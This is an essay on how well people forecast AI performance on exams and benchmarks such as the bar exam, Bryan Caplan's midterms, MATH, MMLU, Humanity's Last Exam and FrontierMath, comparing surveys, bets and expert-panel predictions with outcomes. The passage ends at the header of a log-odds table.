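The essay results are harder to explain by a change of opinion. Respondents asked for a year gave slightly later dates in 2019 than in 2016, perhaps because the 2019 task was a ten-page college essay. Those asked for probabilities gave even odds within 20 years in 2016, but within 5 years in 2019. Each group had only 17 to 27 members, so chance could account for some of the differences, but a gap this large suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

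### The surveyors' side

Grace and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that their respondents are experts in AI but have no known skill at forecasting, and that the large effects of small wording changes are evidence against the accuracy of even the combined forecasts. People asked for probabilities usually give later dates. The team does not know which form of question is more accurate, so it gives both equal weight. It kept all the 2016 tasks in the later survey, whether or not AI could already do them, which allows comparisons between years.

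They defend the surveys by arguing that researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, so their guesses should be considered alongside hardware trends and the views of professional forecasters. They add that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. In 2022, however, the respondents' errors on the question-answering tasks were mostly in the same direction, so averaging did not cancel them out.

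The researchers best placed to know how AI would progress may have been less likely to answer. In 2023, Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The team found little connection between most such characteristics and people's forecasts, so these differences in response rates probably did not change the results much.

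ChatGPT and GPT-4 both appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the forecasts for individual tasks moved only modestly. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11. On average, it moved one year earlier. Because the surveys were 14 months apart, the average expected wait fell by about two years.

For the exam-like tasks, Grace and colleagues also compared the answers of people who were asked to name a year. The typical answer fell by about 5 years for questions with no definite answer, 2.3 years for open-ended factual questions and 1.2 years for the history essay. If the answers were measured in years from each survey, about a year of each fall is just the time between the surveys. The Putnam answer fell by 2.9 years, but the uncertainty ranged from a delay of 5 years to an advance of 11.

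## Predictions and bets about particular exams

A few people made dated predictions about particular exams, sometimes with money at stake. Some of these people had just watched a model take the exam. None of the researcher surveys included a question about when AI would pass a professional exam.

### The bar exam

Lawyers in nearly all of the United States must pass a bar exam before they can practise. In the version that most states use, half the marks usually come from a multiple-choice part with 200 questions, 25 of which are unscored trials. The questions describe invented disputes, with some details included only to mislead. In one, a train has hit a car at a crossing. A neighbour who did not see the accident wants to testify that the train always sounds its whistle there, and the candidate must decide whether the court can hear this. (It can, as evidence of a routine practice.)

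Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, gave a full practice version of this part to GPT-3.5, a close relative of the model behind the first ChatGPT. They bought the questions from the organisation that sets the exam, choosing a document unlikely to be in the model's training data. They ran 107 sample exams with different instructions and settings. The model did best when asked to rank its top three answers, when its first choice was right 50.3% of the time. Human candidates average 68%, and about 60% is enough to pass in many states.

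Bommarito and Katz had spent thousands of hours on similar problems over two decades, and the score was well above what they expected. They concluded it was "quite possible" that a model would pass within 0 to 18 months.

Their data showed that the model's first two choices included the right answer 71% of the time. It ranked the right answer first in about 50/71, or 70%, of those cases. Raising that share to 60/71, or 85%, would have been enough to pass, without the model learning any more law.

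GPT-4 passed about two and a half months later. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, by the same two researchers and two colleagues, reports a score of 75.7% on the multiple-choice part, well above the human average. GPT-3.5 averages 45.1% in that paper, five points below its best result in the earlier one. The choice of instructions and settings therefore affected the score, but much less than the change of model did.

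The prediction was right, but it can't receive a Brier score because "quite possible" is not a probability. Bommarito and Katz based their 18-month timeframe on "anecdotal evidence" about GPT-4 and another family of models. It was also partly a prediction about a release date, because the model that passed had probably been trained by the time they wrote. At least one contestant in the Hypermind forecasting contest knew GPT-4's MMLU score many months before its release. According to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning*, Katz began testing GPT-4 soon after making the prediction, and OpenAI released the results with the model on 14 March 2023.

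The college also reports that GPT-4 passed every part of the exam, including the essays. The researchers put it near the 90th percentile of candidates. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a reanalysis by Martinez, who put it lower, at the 68th percentile of July candidates and slightly below the median of qualified lawyers. He put it at only the 15th percentile of qualified lawyers on the written parts. These lower estimates hardly affect the prediction about the multiple-choice part, where GPT-4 was strongest.

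### An economist's midterms

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, also tested a model before making a prediction. His colleague Alex Tabarrok had told him that AI could already beat most of their economics students. In January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest midterm in labour economics, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D.

Matthew Barnett, who had written the Metaculus question about MATH scores in 2025, then challenged Caplan to a bet. *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023) sets out the terms. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan marks the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six. The stake is $500, which Barnett paid in advance. If Barnett thinks an exam is flawed or the marking unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok,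 who may replace that exam with an older one.

Caplan reasoned mostly about technology in general. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies "grossly" overpromise and underdeliver, and thought the excitement about AI looked like mass hysteria. One reader replied that someone who dismisses new technologies on this basis will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss all the ones that matter until their importance is obvious. Another expected AI to become very useful but was wary of the bet, because passing exams has little economic value and developers might not work on it.

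GPT-4 came out two months later. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett gave it the same exam and scored its answers 66 out of 100, where 60 is enough for an A. A reader then reran the test for Caplan, who marked it himself. *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) reports a score of 73, which would have been the fourth-highest in the class.

The two totals are close despite large differences in the marks for individual questions. On a question about inflation and the minimum wage, GPT-4 got 8 out of 20 from Barnett and 17 from Caplan. On one about student loans, it got the right answer and full marks in Barnett's test, but the wrong answer and 4 out of 10 in Caplan's. Some of the variation comes from the marking and some from the model, which gave different answers each time. Both men marked it down for denying that mechanics' wages will "definitely"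 rise if the government starts licensing mechanics without improving their work. One of Barnett's readers thought the official answer was debatable, because a licence that is easy to get might not reduce the number of mechanics.

Caplan was unusually clear about what he had expected: perhaps a C in 2023, a B three years later, and an equal mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam has an independent probability $p$ of earning an A, the probability of at least five As out of six is

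$$6p^5(1-p) + p^6.$$

With $p = 0.5$ this is 11%, so Caplan's original expectations implied about an 89% chance that he would win. After GPT-4's result on that one exam, he put his chance at only 10–15%, which corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.9. The score was about 30 points above the top of the C range he had thought plausible for that year.

Caplan wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him, but he did not concede. He wondered whether his blog post about the exam had got into GPT-4's training data, though knowledgeable friends assured him it had not. To check, he gave GPT-4 a newer exam, and it scored 74 out of 90, with an A starting at 50 (Caplan, 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

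The bet still has more than two years to run. In February 2025, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a page on the prediction market Manifold, showed Caplan with a 7% chance of winning. But AI does not get an A on every university exam. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, took eight real law-school exams and got seven grades in the A range and one B+. If Caplan's exams were equally hard for GPT-5.5, the same formula would give Barnett about an 83% chance of winning.

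The law teachers thought GPT-5.5 was no better than OpenAI's o3 had been a year earlier, and arguably worse. o3 got one of its low grades because the Supreme Court had overturned an important precedent in administrative law after the model's training data ended. Caplan's bet uses his latest exams, so a model could also lose marks there for not knowing recent material.

### The University of Tokyo entrance exam

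Japan's National Institute of Informatics started the Todai Robot Project in 2011, and its team spent five years building a system for one exam. "Todai" is the usual short form of the University of Tokyo. NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) gives two targets, a high score on the national university admissions test by 2016 and a pass in the university's own entrance exam by March 2022, the end of Japan's 2021 financial year.

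The team did not say how likely it was to meet these goals, but it set public dates and measured its progress with mock exams. The project's director, Noriko Arai, still gave 2021 as the target in an interview with the Government of Japan (2016) early that year, but the team gave up in November.

The system did better than this suggests. *AI project shifting focus after robot flunks university exam again* (2016) reports that it scored 57.1 in its fourth mock exam, on a scale where the average candidate gets 50 and one standard deviation is 10 points. If scores follow a bell curve, it beat about three quarters of the candidates. But it did no better overall than the year before, scoring higher in physics and lower in mathematics. Arai told The Japan Times (2016) that AI was bad at questions that require "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". Inverse's *Todai Robot Gives Up on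 Getting Into the University of Tokyo* reports that the team turned to written answers instead.

The original target was almost certainly too optimistic. In March 2022 the best published score on MATH was still 6.9%, so no known system was likely to pass Japan's hardest entrance exam. Arai was right to withdraw and right about the obstacle, at least for the methods of the time. But six and a half years later, GPT-4 overcame that obstacle when it passed a bar exam full of long, deliberately confusing stories, without having been built for that exam.

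### Seven milestones and 57 subjects

Nine months before he challenged Caplan, Barnett had offered to bet against fast AI progress. In April 2022 someone posted on the forum LessWrong that there was a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which listed seven achievements. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of them would happen by the start of 2026, and also offered a second version with a deadline of 2030. By the end of 2022 Barnett thought he would probably lose, and he reviewed the list to see what he had missed.

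| Achievement | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every MMLU subject | The trend pointed to a score above 90% within a few years |
| A training run using 10<sup>30</sup> operations or $1 billion of hardware | The trend in computing power would get there in about three and a half years |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
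| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Faulty programs could pass its checks |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold may be easier to win than he had thought |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at human speed | He still expected to be right |
| Teslas that drive 100,000 miles per major mistake | Many people drive further than that in a lifetime |

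Barnett was shocked at how poor his reasoning had been on almost every item. He could have found most of these problems in April by looking at the test questions or extending a published trend.

Readers had objected to the terms from the start. In the 2030 version, a person betting on fast progress risked $3 to win $1, so the bet was worth taking only for someone who put the chance of two or more achievements above 75%. The post that provoked the offer had claimed a probability of only 30%, and one critic said that a person could consistently believe the post and decline the bet. Barnett answered that the achievements fell far short of dangerous AI, so anyone who thought danger was near should find them much more likely. Another reader pointed out that winning would return 33% over eight years, less than an index fund might earn, and nothing if the feared catastrophe happened.

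Two people accepted the bet. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, and Besiroglu on 23 December. Neither had strictly lost yet, but they would have lost anyway, because at least two of the seven achievements came before the 2026 deadline. The best systems were above 90% on MATH by mid-2024 and reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

The MMLU condition required a score of 80% in each of the 57 subjects, which is harder than averaging 80%. GPT-4 averaged 86.4%, but Barnett doubted that it had passed 80% in every subject. If its subject scores followed a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 8 points, about 12 subjects would be below 80%. Errors in the answer key also matter more, because if a fifth of the official answers in one subject were wrong, even a perfect system would score only about 80% there. Laboratories usually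 announce only the average, so it is unclear when a system first met the condition.

One reader of the offer was more sceptical than Barnett and Besiroglu and answered "no" on MMLU for both 2026 and 2030. The reader thought there was too little structured data and too little incentive for AI to master some of the subjects, unless someone built "a powerful unsupervised AI". That phrase fairly describes a large language model, which learns mainly from ordinary, unlabelled text. The same reader ruled out 90% on MATH and Olympiad gold by 2030, but AI achieved both more than four years before that deadline. The reader declined an offer to bet on these views.

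This reader and the one wary of Caplan's bet both reasoned that AI would not master exams that nobody had a reason to train it for. But general-purpose models can improve on an exam without anyone training them specifically for it.

### A test for virologists

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when a language model would match a top-performing team of virologists on a written test about solving laboratory problems. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median answer was after 2030, and that most of the experts thought it would probably happen between 2030 and 2040.

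The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio, a research organisation that had helped create the test, to measure how well such teams do on it. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 already matched a top team. The median forecast was therefore at least five years too late.

Matching a team is also harder than matching a typical expert. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that individual virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The model scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts on questions chosen to suit each of them.

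The respondents knew the field but had to guess what current models could do in it. This resembles the 2022 survey of AI researchers, where the median respondent predicted that several abilities AI already had were years away. But here the institute had a written test with a human comparison, so it could check the guesses almost immediately.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters and 47 experts to predict the results of a randomised trial in which beginners attempted practical laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. The models helped less than most respondents had expected, whereas forecasters had underestimated AI on the written test. The respondents also overestimated the beginners who had no AI. Their median forecast was that 12% would succeed at three core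 tasks, but only 7% did.

### Does it help to test a model first?

The cases differ in how much the forecasters had seen of AI on the exam in question.

| Forecaster | Experience with the exam | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommarito and Katz | Had just tested GPT-3.5 | Pass "quite possible" within 18 months | Passed in 2.5 months |
| Caplan | Had just tested ChatGPT | As on half his exams by 2029 | As on both exams tried by April 2023 |
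| Todai Robot team | Tested its own system repeatedly | Pass by March 2022 | Gave up in 2016 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Had not studied the tests closely | At most one of seven achievements by 2026 | At least two by July 2025 |
| Virology respondents | Knew the field, not the models' scores | Median after 2030 | Matched by 2025 |

Bommarito and Katz, who made the only clearly successful forecast, had just tested a model, but so had Caplan. His test accurately measured how good ChatGPT was in January 2023 but not how fast AI was improving, and for that he relied on the history of other technologies. The model Bommarito and Katz tested also failed, but they considered how close it had come to passing and what they had heard about its successor.

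Access to that kind of news may have mattered more than the test. Katz was working with GPT-4 before its public release, while Caplan was an outsider who had tried a public chatbot. Bommarito and Katz also had an easier task, since they were forecasting 18 months ahead and Caplan six years. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations.

A second result on the same exam is more informative than the first because it gives some idea of the rate of change. After his second result, Caplan went from being very confident of winning to expecting to lose. The Todai team also had repeated results, but they barely improved between 2015 and 2016, and extending that trend would have suggested that a pass was far away. The trend came from one system built with the methods of the time, so it gave no information about the language models that came later.

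### Which bets become public

These cases are an unrepresentative sample of predictions about exams. People bet only when they disagree strongly enough to risk money, and a bet attracts the most attention when a confident person loses. Someone who privately expected GPT-4 to get a B, and was nearly right, had little reason to write about it.

Caplan's record shows how much the choice of bets matters. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) counts more than 20 public bets without a loss, and Barnett puts the run at 24 wins. A person would need about a 97% chance of winning each of 24 independent bets to have an even chance of winning them all. Caplan evidently looks for opponents who have made extreme claims, and his record is good evidence that he can recognise them. It is weaker evidence about a claim like Barnett's, which was much more moderate than those Caplan usually bets against.

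When someone collects forecasts, the wrong ones by AI enthusiasts are just as easy to find. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and rates it mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so the forecast got a Brier score of 0.36, worse than a 50% forecast would have earned.

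## Forecasts of harder tests, 2025 and 2026

By 2025, forecasters could see how much the 2021 crowd had underestimated MATH and MMLU scores. The best systems had little left to gain on either test, so researchers had built harder ones. Forecasts of scores on the new tests give some idea of whether forecasters had corrected the earlier error.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Hendrycks, who had led the work on MMLU and MATH, helped to organise a much harder successor, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It has 2,500 questions on subjects from Biblical Hebrew to advanced mathematics. Specialists wrote the questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes, and the organisers rejected any that leading models could already answer. One question in the exam is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice,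 and 14% include an image.

This selection kept the first scores low. GPT-4o got 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 got 8.0%, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*. Phan and colleagues still thought it "plausible" in early 2025 that models could exceed 50% by the end of the year, but they gave no probability, so the forecast can't be scored.

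Forecasters on Metaculus expected even more. An August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) shows a median forecast of 64.6% for the best score on the full test before 2026, with half the probability between 50.6% and 75.1%. The highest score that month on the official leaderboard, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), was 25.3%, so the median implied a gain of 39 points in under five months. Only 14 people had forecast, and some may not have updated their forecasts. Another copy, probably later because it counts 24 forecasters, shows a Metaculus forecast of 55.4%.

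The record on the full test at the end of 2025 was probably between 38% and 45%, although systems with tools may have done better. On 2 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the Center for AI Safety's dashboard with 38.3%, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). Companies' own figures were higher. The best 2025 result listed in There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* is 44.4%, which xAI reported for Grok 4 Heavy in July. By either figure, the August median forecast was at least 20 points too high, and the result fell below the middle half of forecasts.

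Bettors did better. In May 2025, Manifold's *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?* (2025) gave a 93% chance of a score above 25% and a 55% chance of one above 50%. The result probably fell between 25% and 50%. The market gave that range a 38% chance, at least as much as it gave any other range.

### How the rules change the score

A score on Humanity's Last Exam can refer to the full test, the full test with tools, or the 2,158 text-only questions, which *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) lists as separate measures.

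Leaving out the images can decide whether a system passes a threshold. If it gets a fraction $t$ of the text questions right and a fraction $i$ of those with images, its full score is about

$$0.86t + 0.14i.$$

A system that scored 52% on the text questions and 30% on the image questions would score 49% on the full test. Its developer could truthfully announce a text-only score above 50%, but that score would not have counted in the Manifold market, which required the full test.

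Tools can affect scores more. In early 2025, o3-mini scored 13% on the text-only questions, while OpenAI's Deep Research, which can browse the web, scored 26.6% on the exam, according to Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score* (2025). Some of that gap comes from the stronger model inside Deep Research. Scale AI removed questions whose answers were easy to find online, but the remaining questions are public, so a browsing system could find their answers.

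The answer key also contained errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected many of the text-only questions, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 39.0% to 46.8%. A similar correction would have taken the dashboard record from 38.3% to about 46%, still below the middle half of the Metaculus forecasts. Errors in the key therefore explain only part of the overestimate.

Models reached the forecast scores within a year of the deadline, at least if results with tools count, so a forecast that missed the score by more than 20 points missed the date by less than a year. There's An AI For That lists its first result above 50% in April 2026, from the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools.

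### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed a larger group about the same year. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people took part. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions and the early results. Lifland had taken part in the 2021 contest, where his MATH forecast was even lower than the crowd's.

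The respondents forecast the best scores AI systems would reach on five tests by the end of 2025. Only FrontierMath is an exam-style benchmark. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a system can fix reported bugs in real software, OSWorld tests whether it can carry out everyday tasks on a computer, and Cybench tests whether it can solve problems from hacking competitions. The results come from Epoch AI, which reviewed the survey with its organisers.

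| Test | Record when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Two median forecasts were almost exactly right, one was 7 points too high, and two were 13 and 20 points too low. Respondents could also give an 80% credible interval, and a little over a third of those answering each question gave a valid one. Across the five tests, about 81% of these intervals contained the result, very close to the 80% expected from perfect calibration. However, these hundreds of people were all forecasting the same five outcomes, so this is much weaker evidence of calibration than hundreds of separate questions would provide.

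Some of the results are uncertain too. The RE-Bench figure is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven problems, and newer models might have beaten it. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its final score is not strictly comparable with the one respondents started from.

The respondents were not typical of AI researchers or the public. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. About 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Those who expected such machines by 2030 made forecasts about as accurate as those who expected them later.

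### The FrontierMath forecast

The survey's most accurate percentage forecast, for FrontierMath, was partly luck. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original problems written by expert mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. OpenAI paid for the test's development and has access to some of the problems.

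When the survey opened, no model had scored above 2%. Three weeks later OpenAI announced o3, with a reported score of about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. These figures are evidently percentage points, because o3's 24% was already above the earlier median, so the two medians were roughly 10% and 50%.

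AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked respondents who forecast before o3 and 275 who forecast after it. Neither group was close, but the combined median happened to be 40%. If AI Digest had closed the survey before the o3 announcement, its forecast would have been about 30 points too low, a miss nearly as large as the 2021 crowd's on MATH. As with Minerva in 2022, a single result moved the forecasts by tens of points.

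The o3 result gave forecasters reason to expect rapid progress. The Epoch AI review reports its writer's May 2025 prediction that the record would clearly exceed 50% by December, with 75% a reasonable forecast. About three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, and the writer had expected models to solve most of those. The review attributes this error partly to giving too much weight to o3's result. OpenAI had measured that result itself, and Epoch AI's own tests of o3 gave at most 18.7%, so forecasters had started from a number somewhat too high.

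By October, bettors were instead forecasting scores that were too low. In Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, they put a 57% chance on a final score below 35% and only 9% on the range from 40% to 45%, where the result fell. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, written when the best single run stood at 29%, reports that some model had already solved 57% of the problems at least once. The next model is likely to reliably solve problems that an earlier one could solve only sometimes, so bettors might have expected more if they had looked beyond each model's average score.

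In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of the test after finding errors in 42% of the problems. If the official answers to all of these problems were wrong, even a perfect system would have scored only about 58% on the old version. Some of the errors were probably less serious, but a forecast score of 75% may have been nearly impossible to reach from the start.

Forecasts of when AI would reach 80% on FrontierMath look better. In July 2025, bettors on Manifold's *By when will AI score &gt;= 80% on FrontierMath* thought 2026 was the most likely year, at 41%, followed by 2027 at 26%. By December 2025, the record was 40.7% on the main set and 18.8% on a harder set called Tier 4, according to Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* (2025). Six months later, Manifold bettors were about 99% sure that AI would reach 80% on both sets during 2026. The corrections to the test may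 have contributed to this.

### What respondents got wrong about the other tests

The respondents' written reasons partly explain the largest error, which was on Cybench. Some thought the test was hard and did not extrapolate from the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. Anthropic did publish a high score, after Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks it attempted.

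The organisers had also given respondents an outdated Cybench record of 35%. A US government institute had already measured 45% for o1, as Binksmith and colleagues later acknowledged. If respondents had expected the same gains over the correct record, the median forecast would have been 72%, half as far from the actual result.

Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, for reasons that still look sensible. Laboratories competed openly on this test, reasoning models suited it, and scores on many other tests had risen quickly after passing the halfway point. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Lifland co-wrote, also forecast too high a score, with the record reaching 85% by mid-2025. The actual figure was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

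Metaculus users answered the same questions in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. In February 2025, their medians were 70.3% for Cybench, 70.8% for OSWorld and 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified. These were closer to the results than the medians of the survey discussed above on the first two tests, and slightly further away on the third. Only 8 to 12 users forecast each score, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

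### Revenue and public concern

AI Digest also asked for forecasts of the combined annualized revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% credible intervals contained the result, the lowest share in the survey.

The starting point was again too low. The organisers gave respondents a total of $4.7 billion that relied on an August figure for OpenAI, while the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of $16/4.7$, or 3.4 times. From the correct base, that would have given

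$$6.4 \times 3.4 \approx 22 \text{ billion dollars},$$

which is still more than a quarter below the result. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. Some people may have confused annualized revenue with the year's total, but few of the written reasons suggest this.

By contrast, respondents overestimated how much public opinion would change. In Gallup's monthly survey, about 0.4% of Americans had named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was a rise to 2%, but the actual rise was to about 0.6%.

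Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, had a similar record. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports overestimating nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath but underestimating revenue, with a prediction of only $17 billion. Cotra notes that this is the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate practical usefulness. The revenue forecast is evidence against the idea that people who expect fast progress overestimate everything about AI, though one year's revenue is only a single observation.

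### The expert panel

AI Digest's respondents were mostly early in their careers and already expected rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has recruited a more senior group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of superforecasters, members of the public, and 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. The median participant spends 44 minutes on each survey.

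Most of the panel's questions have not yet resolved, but one of its forecasts for 2026 is already certain to be too low. In late 2025, the experts predicted the record score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

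The experts' forecast error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader pointed out that the score came from a set of only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly 7 points. The best earlier models had each solved one, the experts' median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Together, the earlier models had already solved three different problems. The experts still underestimated what one model could do, but luck on a few problems could change a score on this test by as much as they expected scores to rise in several years.

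The panel also seems to have underestimated progress on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR rates software tasks by how long a human expert needs for them, and reports the length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. When a new survey opened in April 2026, the figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. More than four fifths of the growth that the experts expected by December had come within three weeks, according to the figures in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In the same survey, the median expert expected general AI in 2050, if it comes this century.

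A third forecast is harder to judge. ForecastBench tests how well AI systems make predictions. In February 2026, the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on it by 2028. By July, the best systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The forecast could still prove right, since it was for AI to beat the superforecasters' score rather than match it. Good Judgment also objects, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), that the institute's published summary gave a very different impression from its full report.

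### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The questions run to the end of December, so the group's results are not yet available. Some individual forecasts can already be compared with what happened.

In January 2026, Cotra published a median forecast of 169 for the year's top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale. The record was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so the forecast was close to the trend. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, a rise of 20 points with more than a month of the year left, as Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. Cotra's forecast was too low, although those for most benchmarks in 2025 had been too high.

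Cotra revised a forecast of METR's time horizon after only a month. The record was just under five hours for tasks that an AI completes half the time, rather than 80% of the time, and Cotra expected it to reach 24 hours by December. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called the original forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. METR may be unable to confirm this, because it had few tasks that long. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours.

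### Had forecasters improved since 2021?

One way to compare the forecasts is to divide the expected gain by the actual gain. In the first round of the 2021 contest, the crowd expected only a small fraction of the actual gain on either exam. AI Digest's respondents came much closer, although they were forecasting about a year ahead instead of nine months.

| Forecast | Expected gain (points) | Actual gain (points) | Expected as a share of actual |
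|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 crowd, MATH | 5.8 | 43.4 | 13% |
| 2021 crowd, MMLU | 3.2 | 13.6 | 24% |
| AI Digest, FrontierMath | 38.0 | 38.7 | 98% |
| AI Digest, SWE-bench Verified | 33.0 | 25.9 | 127% |
| AI Digest, OSWorld | 35.5 | 48.1 | 74% |
| AI Digest, Cybench | 27.0 | 47.0 | 57% |
| Expert panel, LiveCodeBench Pro | about 7 | at least 26 | at most 28% |

The published forecasts did improve, but perhaps only because different people made them. The 2021 contest drew mostly generalists, whereas AI Digest attracted people who followed AI closely and expected it to transform the world soon. Such people might also have beaten the crowd in 2021, but nobody collected their forecasts then. The expert panel is a broader group, and its median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro predicted about as small a share of the actual progress as the 2021 crowd's forecast did for MMLU.

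The 2025 forecasters also had more evidence. Very few systems had attempted MATH in 2021, whereas several laboratories were competing on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2024. Two thirds of AI Digest's ranked respondents had seen o3's results before they answered. Those who answered before o3's results came out made much the same mistake on FrontierMath, where the best score was still close to zero, as the 2021 forecasters had made on MATH.

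The 2021 crowd's largest errors on MATH were in its forecasts for two and three years ahead. AI Digest's respondents forecast only one year ahead, so their results do not show whether they could have done better than the 2021 crowd over longer periods. The expert panel makes longer forecasts, and GPT-5.2 reached the panel's median forecast for the 2030 LiveCodeBench Pro score about five years early.

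## Why the early forecasts were too low

The worst underestimates all came when the best score was still close to zero. This was true of MATH in 2021, of FrontierMath before o3's results came out, and of the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro in late 2025. The MMLU forecast for June 2022 was also too low, although the record on that test was already above 50%. These errors are hard to compare in percentage points, because a gain of 6 points means much more at 7% than at 54%.

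### The errors in log-odds

The log-odds of a score $p$ are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Log-odds are zero at a score of 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by about 2.7, which raises a score of 1% to 2.7%, or a score of 50% to 73%. The table gives the log-odds in brackets.

| | Record, August 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Expected step | Actual step |
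|---|---|---|---|---|---|
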